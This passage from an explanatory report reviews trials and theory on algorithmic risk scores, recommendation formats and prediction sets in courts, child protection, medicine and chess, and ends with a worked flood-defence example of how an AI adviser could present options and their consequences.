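*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The tool clearly changed decisions for some groups. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

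Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. The score didn't separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail seemed to deter few people. They estimate that the bail decision affects the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If that is right, changing the decision for 13 in every 100 people who scored 5 would prevent misconduct by fewer than one of them (13 × 5% = 0.65). Even a score that perfectly predicted who would offend would be of little use for choosing bail if it didn't also predict whom bail would deter.

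A larger trial in Utah had more favourable results. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases in four counties where judges decided from paper files and were much harsher than the tool. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges who could see the recommendation required cash in 72% of cases, compared with about 80% for judges who couldn't.

The paper's figures imply that the overall share of defendants released without cash bail rose from 18% to 24%. About 16% of defendants were rearrested within two years without the tool and 17% with it. A rough interval for the difference runs from 0.6 points lower with the tool to 2.3 points higher. The tool therefore spared some people cash bail without a detectable rise in rearrests. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how harmful it is to impose cash bail on anyone, whether or not they would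 have offended. The researchers tried a range of values and found that the greater this harm, the stronger the case for showing judges the tool.

They also propose replacing risk scores with "triage scores", which would reflect what happens under each decision. If two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest, and bail would halve the risk for only one of them, they would get the same risk score but different triage scores. The researchers have not built such a score for any court, and doing so would require causal evidence that ordinary records rarely provide.

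### When judges have other aims

Judges may also depart from a risk score because they care about something it leaves out. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for sentencing in 2003. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the economists found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges have long been lenient toward young people, who get higher scores because they are more likely to reoffend. A judge who overrides the score for a 19-year-old may agree with the forecast and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

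Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges also departed from the advice in ways that are harder to defend, because they meant longer sentences for Black defendants. In another study, of 62 bail judges, some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently by using details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though such an address predicted little.

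A recommendation can influence judges even if it gives them no new information about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received a recommendation to be lenient in some cases but not others. The recommendation made them more lenient in borderline cases. Albright argues that it protected their reputations, since a judge who had followed official advice would get less blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

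Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these risk-scoring tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A review of 22 non-randomised studies found more favourable results, with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85), but it rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias. Courts often adopt a risk score as part of a wider reform, which makes the score's own effect hard to isolate. New Jersey, for example, detained far fewer people after it introduced a score in 2017, but it was also moving away from cash bail.

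### Screening calls about children

Child-protection agencies in the United States handle about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning and have only minutes per call to decide which ones to investigate.

The tool they tested predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home within two years, and gives a score from 1 to 20. It had an AUC of 0.76. It relies mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and doesn't take the new allegation into account. For 17 months, a computer randomly chose the households whose scores the teams could see. The teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

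Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to follow 4,681 children, so the agency's view of a family didn't affect the results. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect into an index of harm. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
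|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits with confirmed maltreatment, per child | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | 0.585 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

All six components of the index fell, but most of the individual results could be due to chance. The researchers had registered the components in advance but not the way they combined them, and they hadn't planned the comparison of the worst 1%. A simple count of the relevant visits fell 13%, with a p-value of 0.100. The trial is good evidence of a benefit, but another county would need to repeat it before anyone could be confident of the size of the benefit.

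The benefit came from investigating more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed healthy. Teams did not do this by following the score, since they investigated about the same share of families as before and no more of the high-scoring ones. Their notes suggest that the score's summary of a family's history let them spend more of the discussion on the new allegation and on what had changed at home.

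Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring teams to investigate children with high risk scores would have produced worse results than letting the teams choose. They used a statistical model for this estimate because the county could not legally rely on the tool alone to make the decisions. One possible reason for the worse results is that a child at high risk doesn't always gain much from another visit. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year.

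The tool may also have reduced unequal treatment. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores, but the rates were comparable when the tool was used. The trial included only 170 Black children, so this result is uncertain.

The courts and the child-protection teams used tools of roughly similar accuracy. One plausible reason their results differed is that an investigation can uncover danger and lead to help, whereas bail seemed to change few people's behaviour in Dane County. The social workers also had vital information that the tool lacked, and the tool made it quicker for them to read a person's history.

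### Agreeing on the action in advance

Disaster agencies have tried to make sure that forecasts lead to action by deciding beforehand what they will do. In anticipatory aid, an agency and its donors agree on a trigger, such as a specific forecast probability of a severe flood, and on who will receive how much money. If the forecast reaches the trigger, the agency pays before the flood arrives.

The trigger has to reflect what the aid is worth as well as how likely the flood is. Suppose helping a household costs $50 and is worth $120 to them if there is a flood and $30 if there isn't. With a flood probability of p, the expected benefit is 30 + 90p, which exceeds the cost when p is above 22%. If officials agree on this trigger in advance, they don't have to argue about it when the river is rising. But with a fixed trigger, a forecast of 21% releases no aid, even if local staff can see that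 a flood is coming.

In July 2020, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh after forecasts of severe flooding on the Jamuna River. Ashley Pople and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), compared recipients with similar households that did not get the money. The recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The agency did not choose recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of getting cash early from the benefit of getting cash at all. To measure the value of the forecast, researchers would have to compare households paid before a flood with households paid the same amount afterwards.

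### The argument over predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a general case against many of these systems in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They use the term for algorithms that predict an individual's future so that an institution can decide how to treat that person. They examined eight such uses and raised seven objections, which they argue apply to all eight and are hard to design away:

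- **Prediction is not intervention.** An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision, as with bail that deters few people.
- **The target is a substitute.** The Colorado tool predicts removal from home because the agency can't observe all abuse.
- **The setting changes.** A model may work less well on people unlike those in its training data.
- **Lives are hard to predict.** More data may not help much.
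- **Accuracy differs between groups.** Wisconsin's scores were more misleading for White students, which put others further down the list.
- **People can't easily contest a decision.** It is difficult to appeal against a statistical pattern.
- **People respond to the measure.** Once a score matters, they have a reason to change whatever it counts.

They conclude that developers should have to show that a system does no harm before anyone uses it.

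A defender can reply that agencies have to choose somehow, and that human judgment has many of the same faults. Judges and social workers also make predictions, often inconsistently and without giving reasons that anyone can check. The Colorado tool was open to several of the seven objections, but the trial still found less harm to children. The objections are good reasons to test a system, but we can't use them to predict the result.

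The reply is strongest where an effective action exists and the agency lacks only a way to decide who should get it. If an agency has N places on a programme, the gain from better targeting is

N × (average benefit to those chosen with the forecast − average benefit to those chosen without it)

Better targeting adds nothing if the programme helps nobody or helps everyone equally, as in the example of tutoring that adds five points for any student. It is useful only if some people benefit more than others and the forecast helps to find them. Perdomo and colleagues concluded that Wisconsin needed programmes that reliably change students' lives more than it needed better ways to find students at risk.

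In 2025, Liu and colleagues, including all four people who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, proposed a more practical approach. They treat introducing a prediction system as a policy change and judge it by whether people fare better than they would have without it. The comparison should include simpler methods an agency might otherwise use, such as fixed priority rules, and the full cost of buying and running the system. By this standard, Wisconsin should compare its warning system with a plain ranking of schools rather than with no system.

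Testing the whole policy can also reveal problems that a better model wouldn't fix. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that estimated the effect of each training programme on each job-seeker. This is the information needed to choose between programmes, but the caseworkers largely ignored the tool's recommendations.

Such tests can take years. The final report on the Dane County trial came out in January 2024, six and a half years after the trial began, and a student in grade 8 won't graduate for almost five years. By the time the results arrive, an agency may no longer use the tool it tested. But it can at least check early whether staff change their decisions, and stop if they don't.

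### Why officials leave forecasts unused

Governments can also ask people to estimate the chances of wars, elections and other events, which is called judgemental forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found through forecasting tournaments that some people, whom he called superforecasters, are exceptionally good at it. At a conference session described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he said that AI may soon come very close to or overtake the best humans. Accurate probabilities would then be easy to get, but officials have made little use of the ones they already had.

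*Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, an essay by a former UK Treasury adviser who now runs a forecasting centre, gives several reasons for this failure. Forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. A bare percentage may never reach a minister, because officials who check the advice send it back as too technical. The essay mentions that Britain and US intelligence both closed their internal forecasting markets. The author is informed but not neutral, having struggled to get funding for the training they offer governments.

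The essay also argues that decision-makers care little whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another, and that numbers are most useful for exposing disagreement. This could be right when a decision depends on a threshold. If a minister should act when the chance of a crisis is above 30%, changing a forecast from 50% to 52% makes no difference. But if one adviser thinks the chance is 20% and another thinks it is 60%, they should recommend different things. They may not notice that they disagree if both call the crisis "a distinct possibility", a phrase that Tetlock says can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

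Experts have reasons to stay vague. Tetlock pointed out that high-status experts gain little from giving a number, since they can at best tie with others, and they may lose standing if they are wrong. An official who asks for probabilities may therefore have to make it safe for advisers to be wrong sometimes.

Practitioners mostly ask instead for help with the steps before and after the forecast. People who built AI forecasting tools told the essay's author that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted a probability. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, likewise told the conference that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about, not with the academic literature. The essay's author would consider forecasting a success if it led to a better-reasoned policy memo, even if the final advice stayed the same. A former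 analyst who commented on the essay said experienced clients get the most from questioning the forecaster and asking how the answer would change under different assumptions.

Juliette Kayyem, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the conference that disaster managers should assume the bad event will happen and judge themselves by the harm they prevent, for example by holding deaths to 4,000 instead of 100,000. Besides the probability of a hurricane, they therefore need to know how many lives an earlier evacuation would save and how many people would leave if told to.

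## Is one recommendation better than a set of options?

An adviser can present a forecast as a probability alone, a single recommendation, a short list of options, or a full list with the likely consequences of each. A single recommendation works best when the adviser knows nearly everything that matters to the choice and will still be there to help with the next one. A set of options works better when the person knows something the adviser doesn't, such as what they want. Researchers have mostly compared two or three of these formats at a time, on tasks as different as chess and emergency calls, so their results can't be compared directly.

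### Bare probabilities

Using a probability well is hard because people have to combine it with what they already know. In a study that a researcher discussed in an interview with MIT IDE, a digital economy research group, people read chest X-rays with help from an AI system. They gave the AI's assessment too little weight overall, and when the AI was uncertain, they did worse with its help than without it.

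They also counted some evidence twice. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before an X-ray, and a shadow on the X-ray doubles the odds from 1:1 to 2:1. A doctor who sees the shadow puts the chance at 67%. If the AI reports 67% because of the same shadow, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 67%. If she treats its report as separate evidence, she doubles the odds again to 4:1 and ends up at 80%.

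A recommendation spares people this arithmetic. That may partly explain why nausea fell at the Utrecht hospital only in the study that gave a suggested treatment along with the predicted risk, although that study wasn't randomised.

### When a recommendation becomes the default

People may also follow a recommendation because they will be blamed less if things go wrong. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) calls this recommendation dependence. People treat the recommended action as the default and depart from it too rarely.

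In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a doctor can admit a patient (safe) or send him home (risky). Admitting a healthy patient costs 1, and sending an ill one home costs 3. If the chance of illness is p, sending him home costs 3p on average and admitting him costs 1 − p. She should therefore send him home if p is at most

1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

Now suppose that if she overrules a recommendation to admit and turns out to be wrong, she personally suffers a further cost of 4, such as an audit, a lawsuit or regret. The patient's interests are the same as before, but after a recommendation to admit, her threshold drops to

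1 / (1 + 3 + 4) = 12.5%

She now admits a patient with a 20% chance of illness, for an average loss of 0.8, when the average loss from sending him home would have been 0.6.

Advice can then be worse than no advice. Suppose the algorithm recommends admitting 100 patients, the doctor already thinks each has a 20% chance of being ill, and the algorithm has no information that she lacks. Without the advice she sends them all home, and the total loss from the 20 who are ill is 60. With it she admits them all, and the total loss from the 80 who are healthy is 80. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible recommendation rule does worse than giving no advice. Good's theorem, that free information can't hurt on average, doesn't apply here because the recommendation changes what the doctor stands to lose as well as what she knows.

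They also show that the algorithm that decides best alone is not generally the best adviser. In their example, the doctor and the algorithm each get a different score between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and the patient is ill if the two scores add up to 1 or more. With the costs above, an algorithm deciding alone should admit everyone whose score is over 0.25. This rule is not very informative as advice, because it recommends admission for three quarters of patients. Recommending admission only above 0.5 gives the doctor more information, and she can weigh the costs herself.

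The table gives the average cost per patient if the doctor knows the algorithm's rule and responds to it in the way that seems best to her:

| Advice | No penalty for overruling "admit" | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| "Admit" above 0.25, otherwise "send home" | 0.234 | 0.252 |
| "Admit" above the best cutoff, otherwise "send home" | 0.188 | 0.195 |
| "Admit", "don't know" or "send home", with the best cutoffs | 0.125 | 0.128 |

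The best single cutoff is 0.5 without the penalty and 0.52 with it, so the algorithm should recommend admission slightly less often if the doctor is reluctant to overrule it. In this example, the doctor's reluctance does little damage, much less than using the algorithm's own decision rule as advice. Adding "don't know" helps because it gives the doctor a third message to learn from and leaves her free to use her own judgement in the middle cases.

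Giving only a probability doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because a doctor may read a high risk score as an instruction to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by withholding scores close to the threshold. If a doctor felt no pressure to comply, withholding scores would do only harm, because she would have less information.

Their 2022 paper is pure theory, but they later tested some of its ideas in an online experiment, reported in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024). Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms, assigned at random. Participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their judgement than with ones designed to be right on their own. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption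 that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than people without help and better than any of the algorithms alone. This result is unusual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and the two together, and the combination came first in only 16.

People don't always defer too much. In a chess experiment reported in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, players ignored too much good advice, and weaker players lost the most by sticking to their own first idea. This is possibly because chess players don't have to justify their moves to anyone. A judge or a doctor may have to justify overruling official advice, and the bail judges in Kentucky seemed to value the protection from blame that a recommendation gave them. People could therefore defer to an adviser much more when they have to answer for their decisions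 than they did in laboratory tests.

### Orders and descriptions

The wording of advice can affect how much people defer to it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Participants read about men in a mental health crisis and decided whether to call for medical help or the police.

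Without advice, participants' decisions showed no bias by race or religion. Some participants received advice from an algorithm that the researchers had deliberately biased against African-American and Muslim men. When it recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts chose to call the police more often for these men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

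The flag and the recommendation came from the same kind of biased algorithm, so the difference came from how the advice was worded. A descriptive flag leaves people to draw the conclusion themselves, which gives them a chance to notice that it doesn't follow. But wording that protects people from bad advice could also make them ignore good advice. The better wording therefore depends on how often the algorithm is wrong and whether its users can tell. The participants also responded to written cases with no consequences, whereas a dispatcher under time pressure might treat a flag as an order.

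### Good moves in unfamiliar positions

Even a correct recommendation can cause trouble if the person has to carry on alone afterwards. In *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. The players completed full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged the moment as critical. In the rest, they had no help.

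Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but on the moves that followed, without help, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who were only told to pay attention improved less on the critical move but played better afterwards. Both kinds of help led to better overall results than no help, so the later mistakes offset only part of the recommendation's benefit.

For expert players, the attention signal gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because knowing that a good move exists helps little if they can't find it.

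Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect. They think being given a move interrupted the players' train of thought and made them put in less effort. A player who finds a strong move has usually worked out what to do next, but a player who is given one has to start planning from a position they didn't intend to reach.

The recommended move may also lead to a position that is harder to play. A chess engine picks the move that is best if both sides play almost perfectly from then on. Suppose one move wins 90% of games with near-perfect play afterwards, but only 45% if the player continues without help. Another wins 75% with near-perfect play and 60% if the player continues without help. The engine recommends the first move, but a player who will get no more help should choose the second.

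In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) built an adviser that makes this adjustment. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of a given rating would move and how their games would end. The adviser recommends the move with the best expected result for a player of that rating.

Twenty players tested the adviser in 600 games in total. Each game began just after the engine's choice of move, the adviser's choice or an ordinary human move. For players rated below 2000, the adviser's moves led to significantly better results than either alternative. Among the weakest players, the adviser's moves outperformed the engine's by more than 35 percentage points. For the strongest players, there was no difference.

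The players started after the move, so nobody had interrupted their thinking or told them what to do. The difficulty of the position alone was enough to make the engine's move a poor choice for weaker players. This doesn't rule out the explanation that Poulidis and colleagues prefer, and both effects may have occurred in their experiment.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to ordinary games, because Narayanan and colleagues deliberately picked positions where their model predicted that the adviser's move would do at least 20 points better than the others. In simulations from randomly chosen positions, the adviser's advantage over the engine was just over two points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Even these figures may be too high, since the model that chose the adviser's moves also played the simulated games.

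The advantage also depends on how often the adviser steps in. In simulated games between 2400-rated players, the engine's moves were better advice once the adviser could step in on more than about 5% of moves. For 800-rated players, the adviser's moves were still better at 50%. With frequent enough help, the player doesn't have to find the difficult follow-up moves alone, so the engine's assumption of near-perfect play becomes more realistic. Similarly, a demanding medical treatment may have the best results among patients who follow it exactly, but a simpler one may be better for a patient who will have to manage it at home.

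### Narrowing the choice

Instead of naming one answer, an adviser can rule out the unlikely ones and let the person choose from the rest. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as animals, vehicles and household objects. An image classifier produced a short list for each photograph, known as a prediction set, by a method called conformal prediction:

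1. Run the classifier on photographs whose categories are known (here, 120 of them), and record the probability it gives to the right category each time.
2. Find a cutoff that the right category reaches in, say, 95% of these photographs.
3. For a new photograph, list every category whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If the new photographs resemble the old ones, the list will contain the right category about 95% of the time. The less confident the classifier is, the longer the list will be.

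When people choose from a list of options, their accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right answer, multiplied by how often they pick it when it is there. Longer lists contain the right answer more often, but people tend to pick it less often from them. For example, if 95% of lists contain the right answer and people pick it from 92% of those, they are right 87.4% of the time. If longer lists raise the first figure to 99% but lower the second to 86%, accuracy falls to 85.1%.

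On their own, people sorted 76.0% of the photographs correctly, and the classifier got 84.8% right. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested whether people should have to choose from the list or be allowed to select "Other" and pick a different category. People did better when they had to choose from the list, at every setting that gave competitive results. Presumably, the "Other" option led people to pass over a correct category on the list more often than it helped them find one the list had left out.

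This seems to contradict the theory of recommendation dependence, in which people do badly because they comply too much, but the people in the two cases know different things. The doctor in the model has a score that the algorithm doesn't have, so she wastes information when she complies. Someone looking at a distorted photograph has the same picture as a more accurate classifier, and usually has little to add except in close cases, where the list leaves the choice to them.

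In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to a series of decisions. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 squares and the player puts out one burning square per turn. An AI agent rated each possible move from 0 to 1, and players could choose only moves whose ratings were within a set distance of the highest. At a distance of 0, they had almost no choice but to follow the AI, and at 1 they could choose any burning square.

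Players did best at a distance of around 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from preventing bad moves, and the players' own judgement added a little more. Straitouri and colleagues describe the task as a toy game and say more research is needed on what determines how much people add. We also can't tell from the experiment how players would have done with an ordinary recommendation that they were free to reject.

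The same research group also cites some evidence from medicine. In one study, a Google tool that lists possible skin conditions improved physicians' and nurses' diagnoses in one out of every eight to ten cases.

A list of options seems to help more when its length varies with the model's uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment with 450 people on three tasks. Some had no list, some had a list of fixed length, and some had a conformal list, which was longer when the model was less sure. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, but people were more accurate with the conformal ones, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations depending on the task. Conformal lists were shorter on average, and their length also indicated how difficult a case was. Reading a list takes time, however, and people were fastest without one on a task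 that involved recognising emotions.

A list still leaves out information that a decision may need. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it isn't clear how a rational person should use a prediction set, whereas they can use calibrated probabilities directly to calculate expected utility. A set that contains both "rain" and "dry" doesn't tell the walker with the umbrella whether the chance of rain is 10% or 60%, and the best choice is different in each case. Sorting photographs avoids this problem because every photograph has one right answer and every mistake counts the same.

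### When the list leaves out the right answer

People who have to choose from a list will be wrong if the right answer isn't on it, and some of them would have been right without help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and measures how often it happens.

Suppose people sort 1,000 photographs and would get 760 right on their own. The lists leave out the right answer for 50 photographs, including 20 that people would have sorted correctly. For the other 950, people pick the right answer 874 times. Their accuracy rises from 76% to 87.4%, but the lists cause harm in 2% of cases.

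Developers can estimate this figure before anyone uses the lists. They need only people's unaided answers and the lists the classifier would have produced:

harm = share of cases where the person is right alone and the list leaves out the right answer

This assumes that anyone who would choose correctly from the full list would also choose correctly from a shorter one that still contains the right answer. The assumption is plausible but impossible to check, because nobody can face the same choice for the first time with both lists. Researchers can test a weaker assumption, but it only lets them work out a range for the harm, and that range is often wide.

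In data from two experiments with photographs, Straitouri and colleagues found that every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and they found a trade-off between harm and accuracy. To limit harm to at most 1% of cases, they had to rule out the most accurate settings.

Their measure counts all mistakes equally. That is reasonable for photographs of chairs and bottles, but in medicine the answer missing from the list may be a rare disease that is fatal without treatment, and a doctor who recognises it needs a way to say so. A hospital might therefore let doctors choose a diagnosis outside the list, even if this makes them slightly less accurate on average, and reserve strict lists for frequent decisions where a single mistake does little harm.

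### Every option, with its consequences

In many decisions, no option is right for everyone. For example, a man with early prostate cancer may have to choose between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, which have different risks and side effects. A patient decision aid is a booklet, video or website that describes each option, often gives the chances of good and bad results, and helps patients work out what matters most to them.

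This is by far the most tested of the four formats. Stacey and colleagues pooled 209 trials with more than 107,000 participants in the 2024 update of the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*. Compared with usual care, decision aids had these effects:

| Measure | Effect of decision aids |
|---|---|
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | About 12 points higher |
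| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.9 times as likely |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | About 10 points lower |
| Feeling unclear about personal values (0 to 100) | About 8 points lower |

The last two rows are parts of a decisional conflict scale, which measures how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a choice. The result on risk matters for any adviser that gives forecasts, because people who misunderstand the chances can't weigh them properly. But it partly reflects whether patients remember numbers that the comparison group may never have seen.

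The trials in the review mostly measured what patients knew and how they felt about the decision, so the review can't show that decision aids make people healthier. Better health may also be the wrong test. A well-informed patient who turns down an operation because he would rather keep his symptoms than accept its risks may end up less healthy but still have made the better choice for himself. The review also found that patients who used decision aids made choices that matched their stated values more often, but this measure depends on patients being able to report their values accurately.

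Most of the trials also compared a full set of options with ordinary care, not with a clear recommendation from a doctor who had asked what the patient wanted. They are therefore strong evidence that a full set of options informs people better than ordinary care does, but they don't settle whether it leads to better decisions than a good recommendation. A patient may also want to see the options first and then hear what the doctor would do.

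### What US regulators allow

The choice between one recommendation and several has legal consequences for medical software in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports health professionals' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One condition is that they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software.

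In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption as covering software that gives a professional a list of options, but not software that gives a specific diagnosis or tells them which treatment to use. A developer whose program found only one sensible treatment therefore had a reason to list a second. The experiments with photographs suggest that unnecessary options may make it harder to pick the right one.

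The FDA relaxed this position when it revised the guidance in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers still have to judge when only one option is appropriate, which can depend on the patient. Surgery may be the only sensible option for most people with a condition, but not for someone who would rather live with the symptoms than risk the operation.

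## What should an AI adviser say about each option?

An adviser that lays out several options still has to decide which ones to include and what to tell the principal about each. Leaving out an option or a fact about one can change what the principal chooses, even if every forecast on the list is accurate.

### Which options to include

Suppose a city council asks an AI adviser to choose among three flood defences. A wall along the river costs $25 million. A basin upstream, which would hold floodwater on farmland, costs $50 million. Removable barriers for riverside houses cost $10 million. Over the next 30 years, there is a 50% chance of no serious flood, a 40% chance of one moderate flood and a 10% chance of one extreme flood. The table gives the total cost of construction and flood damage in each case, in millions of dollars, using invented figures:

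| | No flood (50%) | Moderate (40%) | Extreme (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Wall | 25 | 25 | 425 | 65 |
| Basin | 50 | 60 | 200 | 69 |
| House barriers | 10 | 75 | 370 | 72 |

The adviser should include doing nothing as an option, even though the council didn't ask about it. If each defence cost $20 million more, doing nothing would be the cheapest option on average, but a council that saw only the three defences would still build the wall.

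The council could also wait. Delaying the wall by a year adds about $1.3 million in expected damage, a thirtieth of the $40 million the wall would prevent on average, so waiting makes sense only if the council will learn something useful in the meantime.

Suppose a year-long study of the river would show whether the chance of an extreme flood is 4% or 16%, and the two results are equally likely. At 4% the wall is best, with an average total of $41 million. At 16% the basin is best, at $78 million. The average of these two totals is $59.5 million. The study costs $1 million and the delay adds about $2 million, so the total is about $62 million, compared with $65 million for building the wall now.

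A small, reversible trial can be just as valuable. The house barriers work only if residents put them up in time. Suppose the average total cost is $54 million if they do and $90 million if they don't, that both are equally likely, and that the council could learn which to expect from a $1 million drill in one district. It would then buy the barriers if the drill went well and build the wall if it didn't. This plan also costs about $62 million on average, even though the barriers looked like the worst of the three defences. Running the study and the drill in the same year lowers the average total to about $60 million.

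### Effects, averages and worst cases

The adviser should forecast what each option would cause, and compare them all with the same baseline. Suppose the wall's engineers compare the wall with doing nothing, and find that it saves $15 million. The basin's promoters compare the basin with a future in which the city keeps building on the flood plain and doing nothing costs $90 million. The basin then appears to save $21 million instead of $11 million, so it looks better than the wall.

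Averages also don't show the wall's main weakness, which is that an extreme flood would go over the top. The city would then have paid for the wall and still suffer $400 million in damage. If the city cannot survive a loss of more than $300 million, the basin is the only safe choice in the table.

The adviser has to cover the ordinary versions of an event as well as the disastrous ones. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes forecasting agents, built on the model Claude Opus 4.6, that considered only the most extreme version. In October 2025, one agent gave a 15% chance that the US would carry out a drone strike or airstrike in Venezuela by the end of the year. Most of its reasons, such as Venezuela's air defences and the lack of an invasion force, applied to a major attack. In December, a CIA drone hit an empty dock there. Another agent gave a 7% chance that nuclear inspectors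 would visit any Iranian site other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of the year. Its reasoning was mainly about the bombed enrichment sites, but inspectors had been visiting undamaged sites since August.

These are a few selected failures, so they don't show how often the mistake happens, but such a mistake could easily change the flood decision. If the adviser considered only the extreme flood and put the chance of any flood at 10%, doing nothing would appear to cost $40 million on average, less than any of the defences. FutureSearch suggests that users state the range of outcomes they have in mind.

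Some things are too uncertain for an adviser to give a useful probability. For example, people may build more houses behind a wall because they feel safe there, which would make an extreme flood more destructive. The adviser can still work out how much this would matter. The wall would no longer rank above the basin if an extreme flood caused more than $440 million in damage, only 10% more than the table assumes. The council can then ask its planners whether that much new building is likely, or restrict building there.

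### Confidence in a forecast and merit in an action

Suppose the city could also buy and demolish the riverside district for $150 million. Nothing would be left there to flood, so the adviser could forecast the total cost almost exactly. If it labelled each option with its confidence in the forecast, demolition would get the highest rating, even though it costs nearly twice as much on average as doing nothing. An adviser rewarded for accuracy would favour demolition for the same reason.

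The house barriers would get a low confidence label because nobody knows whether residents will use them. A council that treated the label as evidence against the barriers would drop them, although this uncertainty is the reason to run the drill. A confidence label can also make a risky option sound safe. An adviser could truthfully report 90% confidence that the wall will cost the city $25 million in total without mentioning the 10% chance that it will cost $425 million.

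The adviser can prevent this confusion by saying which forecast its confidence applies to. If it writes "We don't know how many residents would put up the barriers," the council can see what it needs to find out. If it only writes "low confidence" next to the barriers, the council could mistake that for a judgment of the barriers themselves.

### Whose values rank the results

The table ranks the options by money, which is a value judgement. Suppose an extreme flood would kill 20 people with the wall and five with the basin. The chance of an extreme flood is 10%, so the basin would prevent 1.5 deaths on average, but it costs $4 million more. A council willing to pay more than about $2.7 million to prevent a death should choose the basin. The adviser can calculate this figure, but the council has to decide whether preventing a death is worth that much.

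The basin would also flood farms outside the city, and the farms' owners don't vote for the council. If the adviser counts only losses to the city, the comparison will omit theirs. It should list them separately, so that the council has to decide how much weight to give them.

### Vague options leave room for steering

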